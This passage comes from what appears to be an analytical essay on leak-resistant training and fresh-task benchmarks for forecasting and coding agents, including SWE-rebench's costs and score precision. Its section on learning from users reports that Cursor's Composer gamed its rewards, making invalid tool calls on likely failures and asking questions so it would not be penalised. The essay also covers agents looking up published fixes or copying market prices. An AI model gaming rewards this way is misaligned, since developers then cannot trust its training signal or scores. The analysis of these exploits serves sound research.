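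However, over five days of observation, the system couldn't find an outcome on schedule for 35.65% of the questions, so it discarded them and the work on them produced no reward. That leaves about 320 graded questions a day, or nearly 2,600 over eight days. Waiting longer would have saved some of the discarded questions, but the agent would then have trained on older attempts. The set-up also trains the agent only on events one day away.

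*FutureWorld*'s agents couldn't look up outcomes that didn't exist yet, but the researchers didn't block prediction markets. An agent could therefore earn a good reward by copying a market's price, much as it could on an older task by looking up the published solution. Many of the daily questions, such as those on local prices, probably have no market.

### Replaying past events

Most researchers who train forecasting models use events that have already happened, hide the outcomes from the model, and then use them to reward its predictions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built such a training set from news articles. Their accompanying post, *OpenForecaster*, explains that training on future events would be too slow because useful feedback would take at least weeks to arrive. Using past events avoids the wait, but their outcomes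 are already known and can reach the model in several ways.

A model may remember the event it is asked to forecast. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a model released on 28 July 2025 and forecast dates from 1 August onwards. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions from June 2023 to April 2025, the month Alibaba released it, so it may already have known some of the answers. Their test questions are all from later months.

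A question can also contain its own answer. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write forecasting questions from articles about the events, and 40% of the samples contained the answer before cleaning. Training on the uncleaned questions could make the trained model worse at forecasting, which they attribute to it learning a shortcut. This is direct evidence that rewarding a model for giving an answer already available to it can damage the skill a developer wants to teach.

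Selecting only resolved questions gives a subtler clue. If a question asks whether something will happen before the end of next year and it has already resolved, the answer is almost certainly yes, because it could not resolve to "no" until the deadline. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, removed this clue from their test set by keeping only questions originally due to close before they collected the data.

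Even when a question is carefully worded, its background material can reveal the answer, because websites and search services sometimes misdate articles. Afifi and colleagues let their agent search the live web about past events, so they needed three filters. One blocks prediction markets and their copies, another removes results and lines dated after the forecast, and a language model checks what remains for hints of the outcome. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which supplied *AlphaBet*'s training events, searches a news archive instead and allows a two-day gap before the recorded closing date when it checks for leaks.

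Finally, training on one question can reveal the answer to another. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used each question once, in date order, because a model that returned to old questions after seeing their outcomes would in effect learn the future. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions come from a Metaculus contest in the second quarter of 2025. A training question from autumn 2025 could therefore have revealed events from the contest period to the model, and the post describes no safeguard against this.

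### What the forecasters learned

In the table, lower Brier scores and calibration errors are better, as are higher Metaculus scores. The studies used different questions, so scores can't be compared across studies. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025 for training and later ones for testing.

| Study | Training questions | Information available in training | Before and after training |
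|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel, Franklin and colleagues | 10,000 real, 100,000 synthetic | Headlines collected beforehand | Brier score 0.215 → 0.190 |
| Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues | 5,120 | Frozen news collection | Brier score 0.247 → 0.179 on Metaculus |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | Research collected beforehand | Metaculus score 38.6 → 45.8 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | Filtered live web | Calibration error 0.185 → 0.128 |
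| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events on 3,965 event dates | Dated news archive | Brier score 0.731 → 0.626 |

The improvements in *Future-as-Label* look the most substantial. Before training, the model did about as well on the Metaculus questions as always answering 50% would, and training improved its Brier score on them by 27%. The improvement was 19% on questions generated the same way as the training data, so the model hadn't merely adapted to that style of question.

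Afifi and colleagues report that their small model did better than much larger ones, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either model, and the market scored 0.189. The test was hard because the researchers had excluded questions on which the market was nearly certain, but the result is still weak evidence of forecasting skill.

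The agent may also have learned to search less because of their filters. It made an average of 3.8 searches per question before training and 2.25 afterwards, partly because it stopped repeating searches that had returned little. In one published run about a possible meeting between Donald Trump and Iran in June 2026, the filter rejected a Wikipedia page on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, and a later search returned only an article from 2024. Giving up early makes sense in that environment but could be a bad habit on the open web. Ye and colleagues got better results with their news archive. They tested evidence gathering and interpretation separately and found that training had improved both.

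*AlphaBet* also gets more training out of scarce events by asking about each one on several dates, almost four on average. The outcome is the same on every date, but the available news changes. A model still learns less from repeated forecasts of one election than it would from forecasting as many different elections.

Uncertain outcomes also require a change to GRPO. The standard version divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues prove that this can shift the probability that training aims for. For an event with true probability *q*, let *σ₁* be the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens and *σ₀* if it doesn't. With large groups, the new target is approximately

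$$\tilde q=\frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1+(1-q)/\sigma_0}$$

Suppose the model's forecasts are all close to a correct 70%. Small differences between them change the Brier score more than twice as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, so *σ₀* is larger than *σ₁* and the target rises to about 84%. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

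### Learning from users' own tasks

Developers of popular agents can also get fresh tasks from the work users bring them. A problem in a user's private codebase usually has no published reference fix, and if a public solution exists, finding it is part of the job. The developer therefore doesn't need to discourage lookups, but also has no test suite to supply the reward.

Cursor instead takes the reward from users' behaviour. Jackson and colleagues explain that the company releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It checks the new version on its own tests before releasing it. Users usually respond to an edit within an hour, so the rewards arrive while the model that made the edit is still the current version.

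In a trial with Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and the company reports no margins of error. The measures also reflect satisfaction rather than correctness, since a user may keep an edit with an unnoticed bug or complain about a correct one.

Composer found ways to exploit these rewards too. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the rewards.

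Few developers have enough users to train this way, and feedback will slow as agents take on jobs that last for hours. Jackson and colleagues describe simulated coding environments as the main way to train such models and present learning from users as a way to capture what simulations miss.

### What suits training now

For coding agents, the practical choice is a large collection of solved or synthetic tasks with access to the solutions blocked. *SWE-rebench V2* packages each executable task with its dependencies so that the tests can run without downloading anything, which removes the most common reason for leaving the network open. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which developers check that every task still works under the isolation limits used in training. For office work and other professional tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes thousands of synthetic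 environments that run locally and are easy to reset.

Developers also have to decide how to treat lookups that get through. An evaluator can drop an affected run, but Composer's invalid tool calls suggest that this is risky in training. If failing without a lookup lowers the reward and a detected lookup only removes the run, an agent that is likely to fail does better by looking up the solution. Scoring the lookup as a failure avoids that incentive. The detector then has to be accurate, because penalising every look at a project's history would teach the agent to avoid a normal programming tool.

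Live outcomes are already practical for forecasts that resolve within a day or so. For longer forecasts, a dated archive is safer than filtered web search, and the developer should use events from after the model's release, in date order.

Unsolved software issues are more useful for checking a trained agent than for training it. A developer could give the agent internet access and a few dozen of these issues, before and after training, and count how often it searches for a finished fix. No fix exists yet, so the developer can measure this habit without rewarding it, and doesn't have to wait for the maintainers' tests.

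## What constant refreshing costs and what the scores can show

A benchmark built on fresh tasks needs new ones every month or so, and every model has to run again on each new set. The leaderboard for SWE-rebench's February 2026 round lists a price for each system, which helps in estimating the cost. The 57 issues in that round already had merged fixes, and a round of unsolved issues would cost considerably more.

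### The work behind each round

Collection is mostly automatic. Nebius' *Behind SWE-rebench* describes building the original dataset from about 21 terabytes of GitHub activity records and the full histories of some 32,000 projects. A monthly round needs only the latest activity, but the software still has to match issues to pull requests and filter them.

Building environments takes more effort because each task needs its own. Installing so many projects exceeded the download limits of public package registries, so Nebius had to set up its own mirrors.

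People then check by hand that each task is solvable and hard enough. Badertdinov says his team has found faults such as a test that demanded the exact wording of an error message, and several images with dates set to the 1970s, which broke any test that depended on the time. Some faults appear only when agents attempt the tasks, so the team prepares 10% more tasks than it needs.

The images take up one to ten gigabytes each, or 57 to 570 gigabytes for the February round. The 860 tasks that Andriushchenko released in June would take up 0.9 to 8.6 terabytes, minus any data the images share. At an assumed price of $0.10 per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost $86 to $860 a month.

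Finally, the agents need machines to run on. Epoch AI reports that one team took several days to run 300 SWE-bench tasks, then cut that to several hours by using 32 machines in parallel. Nebius has run up to 8,000 agent containers at once, partly on spare capacity in machines it already had for training models. Most evaluators would have to rent the machines.

### The model bill

SWE-rebench lists a cost per problem for 34 systems in the February round, and these costs add up to $23.62. With 57 tasks and five runs of each, the bill is

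$$23.62\times 57\times 5\approx \$6{,}700$$

This assumes that the listed cost covers one attempt. If it covers all five, the bill would be about $1,350. AI Productivity, a news site, describes it as the cost of one attempt, but SWE-rebench's published method doesn't define it. The turn counts also suggest that it covers one attempt. Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged about 154 turns per problem on the leaderboard, and its developers reported about 130 turns for a single run late in training. If the leaderboard's figure covered five attempts, each would have averaged only about 31 turns.

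The table shows how unevenly the cost is spread.

| System | Cost per attempt | Cost of 285 attempts | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.12 | $319 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | $0.63 | $180 | 62.8 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | $0.14 | $40 | 59.6 |
| Claude Code | $4.91 | $1,399 | 58.4 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | $0.08 | $23 | 38.3 |

Claude Code alone accounts for a fifth of the total. Badertdinov estimates that caching, which lowers the price of reusing text a model has already processed, cuts costs in his team's set-up to about a quarter of what they would otherwise be.

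The $6,700 leaves out labour, storage, machines, spare tasks and repeated runs. Labour could easily cost as much as the models. If a programmer earning $100 an hour spent an hour on each of 63 candidate tasks, the checks would cost $6,300. But the team doesn't pay the full model bill, because SWE-rebench receives free credits from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and StepFun.

SWE-rebench has since moved to larger and less frequent batches. The news site AI-Radar describes a set of 110 Python tasks from March, April and part of May 2026. TheWinCentral, another news site, reports results that appear to come from this set. GPT-5.5 scored 58.9% at medium effort, at about $0.98 per task, and 62.7% at the highest setting, at about $2.25. Five runs of all 110 tasks would cost about $540 at medium effort or $1,240 at the highest setting. If 34 systems took part at February's average price, the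 whole batch would cost about $13,000, but it covers more than two months.

An even newer edition adds Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript, according to Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks*. The choice of models will affect its cost as much as the number of tasks will. On Senior SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark, Snorkel AI (2026) lists average output costs of $2.98 for Claude Fable 5 and $0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

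Using unsolved issues would cost much more, because the evaluator pays for every attempt but can grade only some of them. If half of the issues eventually get a pull request, the evaluator would need to attempt about 650 issues to get 50 gradable tasks, based on SWE-rebench's yields. Running all 34 systems five times on each issue would cost about $77,000, compared with $5,900 for 50 issues that already have fixes. Running each system once per issue would cost about $15,400.

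### How precise a score from 57 tasks is

The 57 tasks are a sample of the issues that an agent might face. For a model with a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error from this sampling is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{57}}\approx 0.065$$

A model that scores 60% could therefore have a true success rate between about 47% and 73% on similar issues, at the usual 95% confidence level.

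The leaderboard gives much smaller errors, such as 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6. SWE-rebench calculates them from the spread of a model's scores over five runs on the same tasks, so they estimate how much the score would change if the team ran Opus again on those 57 tasks. They don't measure how much it would change on a different set of 57 tasks.

Opus solved 34 tasks in all five runs and never solved 17, so only the other six could make its score vary between runs. Its error from task sampling is still about six points, roughly nine times the listed figure, and a hundred more runs on the same tasks would hardly reduce it.

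An evaluator with a fixed model budget should therefore prefer more tasks to more repeats. Running 285 tasks once costs about the same as running 57 tasks five times, and it reduces the standard error to 2.9 points. But the evaluator then has to build and check five times as many tasks, and can no longer tell a model that always solves a task from one that solved it once by chance. For unsolved issues, where most attempts are never graded, one or two runs per task would be a better use of money than five.

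### First place and tenth place

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, only 5.3 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tenth. If the two models had attempted different tasks, the standard error of that gap would be about nine points, so the gap would be very weak evidence that Opus is the better model.

They attempted nearly the same tasks, which helps. A hard task lowers both scores, so most of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out when the evaluator compares the models task by task. Suppose each model runs once, *b* is the number of tasks only the first model solves, and *c* is the number only the second solves. The standard error of the gap is then

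$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error of a three-task gap out of 57 depends on how many tasks only one of the two models solves. If Opus solves three tasks that Sonnet fails and Sonnet solves none that Opus fails, the standard error is 3.0 points. If the counts are ten and seven, it is 7.2 points. Even the first case is weak evidence that Opus is better, because if the models were equally good, all three tasks would favour the same model a quarter of the time.

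Five runs per task can reveal a difference that is more consistent across tasks. If Opus had one more success out of five on each of 15 tasks and the models tied on the rest, the gap would still be 5.3 points, but its standard error would be only 1.2 points. The published totals give some support to this pattern. Opus solved 40 of 57 tasks at least once, and Sonnet's percentages fit 39 of 56, so the models differ more in reliability than in the number of tasks they can solve. To check whether the difference is consistent, the evaluator needs the results for each task and should leave out the task that Sonnet apparently didn't complete.

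nilenso's *Checking my model vibes against SWE-Bench Pro* (2026) shows how much a paired comparison can reveal with a larger set. It matched Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 616 tasks that both had attempted. Their success rates were close, but Sonnet cost a median of 6.33 times as much on the same task.

### Scores that rose in a month

A model's score can also change a lot from one round to the next. In the table, the February scores come from SWE-rebench. The January scores come from AI-Radar, except those for Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, which come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*.

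| System | January, 48 tasks (%) | February, 57 tasks (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7 | 65.3 | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0 | 64.4 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 60.0 | +12.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8 | 57.4 | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1 | 62.8 | +20.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 58.5 | +20.6 |
| Claude Code | 52.9 | 58.4 | +5.5 |

The January figure for Opus 4.6 is less certain than the others. Wizwand lists 52.9% for it, but AI-Radar gives that score to Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Both sites also list 70.8% for tasks solved at least once, so Wizwand has probably put the Claude Code result under the model's name. SWE-rebench's own notes on January confirm the two Kimi scores but don't give one for Opus.

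The models presumably didn't improve by 13 to 21 points in a month, so the test must have become easier for them. One possible reason is that the later set happened to contain easier tasks. For a single model, the difference between scores on a 48-task set and a 57-task set has a standard error of nearly ten points, so a rise of 13.6 could be due to chance. Six models all rose by at least 12.9 points, but that doesn't rule this out, because they were all tested on the same tasks.

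In February, the team also removed worked examples from the prompt and dropped the 80-step limit. For some tasks, it began to supply the names and descriptions of functions that the tests call, which should raise scores. Dropping the limit probably affected some models more than others. When the team doubled it for GPT-5 at high effort in September 2025, the score rose by only two points, but DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84 steps in February and would often have hit the old limit.

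Claude Code offers a rough check because it doesn't use the team's prompt or step limit. It gained 5.5 points, eight fewer than the same model gained in the team's set-up. The new method may account for the difference. However, eight points is only four or five tasks, and Claude Code sometimes stops to ask a question without ever producing a patch.

Comparisons between models shifted too. In January, Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by 5.9 points, and SWE-rebench's notes described it as substantially better. In February, K2 Thinking was 1.1 points behind.

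### Making the months comparable

The evaluator can repeat some old tasks in the new round. If the same model does better on them, the new method is the likely cause, while any further rise on the new tasks suggests that those are easier. Adding 20 of January's tasks to the February round would cost about $2,400 for all 34 systems, or about $210 for three reference models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7). However, newer models may have been trained on the old fixes, and old tasks can become so easy that nearly every model solves them, which leaves them little use for detecting a change in difficulty. Vals AI has stopped running new models on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Opus 5 scores 97%.

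Running older models on new tasks avoids both problems. The same three reference models would cost about $600 for a full February round. If they all score ten points higher than before, a newcomer's high score is less impressive. SWE-rebench already keeps some models from one round to the next, but it retired ten in March 2026. Commercial models may not stay available for long, since their developers withdraw them, so open models, which anyone can store, are safer choices.

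A difficulty model can combine results from many rounds. The Rasch model, from educational testing, estimates the chance of success from the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty, much like the Elo ratings for contest problems. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted it to the results of 134 systems on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For pairs of one success and one failure left out of the fitting, the model gave the success a higher probability 94% of the time.

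The calculation takes almost no compute, but it needs many systems' results on each task, and the rounds must share some systems or tasks to be linked. Stanford AIMS Lab also holds results for 6,271 SWE-rebench tasks, but from only one agent, so nobody can tell whether a failure means the task was hard or the agent was weak.

Pooling tasks from several months reduces the standard error for a 60% score to 4.7 points with 110 tasks and 1.7 points with 860. Running the 34 systems once on all 860 tasks would cost about $20,300 at February's prices, and five runs about $102,000. But most of those tasks are older than the newest models, so the evaluator would have to exclude them or accept that the models may reproduce fixes from their training data. Collecting enough new tasks for a standard error of three points takes nearly five months at 57 tasks a month, and developers will have released other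 models by then.

### Runs that nobody can repeat

SWE-rebench can correct a result weeks later. In April 2026, it reran Junie on February's tasks with a different main model. It can reuse old tasks because it relies on restrictions to prevent agents from looking up fixes, rather than on the fixes being unpublished.

An open run on unsolved issues can't be corrected this way. Badertdinov reports that operational problems invalidate one or two model runs a month. If that happened in an open round, the evaluator would have to repeat the run before anyone published a fix or lose the result. A model released a month later couldn't take the same test, because many of the fixes would be online by then. The evaluator could carry over old tasks or pool past months only by running new models on the old tasks in isolation, and the scores would then mix two kinds of test. Running reference models on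 each new set of tasks would still work.

Evaluators can preserve part of an open run by publishing the patches, transcripts, Docker images and copies of the pages the agents read. Other people can then regrade the patches or look for copying that the first audit missed, but they can't test whether the agent would produce the same patch again. The closest substitute is to run the same model on a new set of unsolved issues. With 57 graded tasks in each set, the two scores could differ by as much as 18 points by chance alone.
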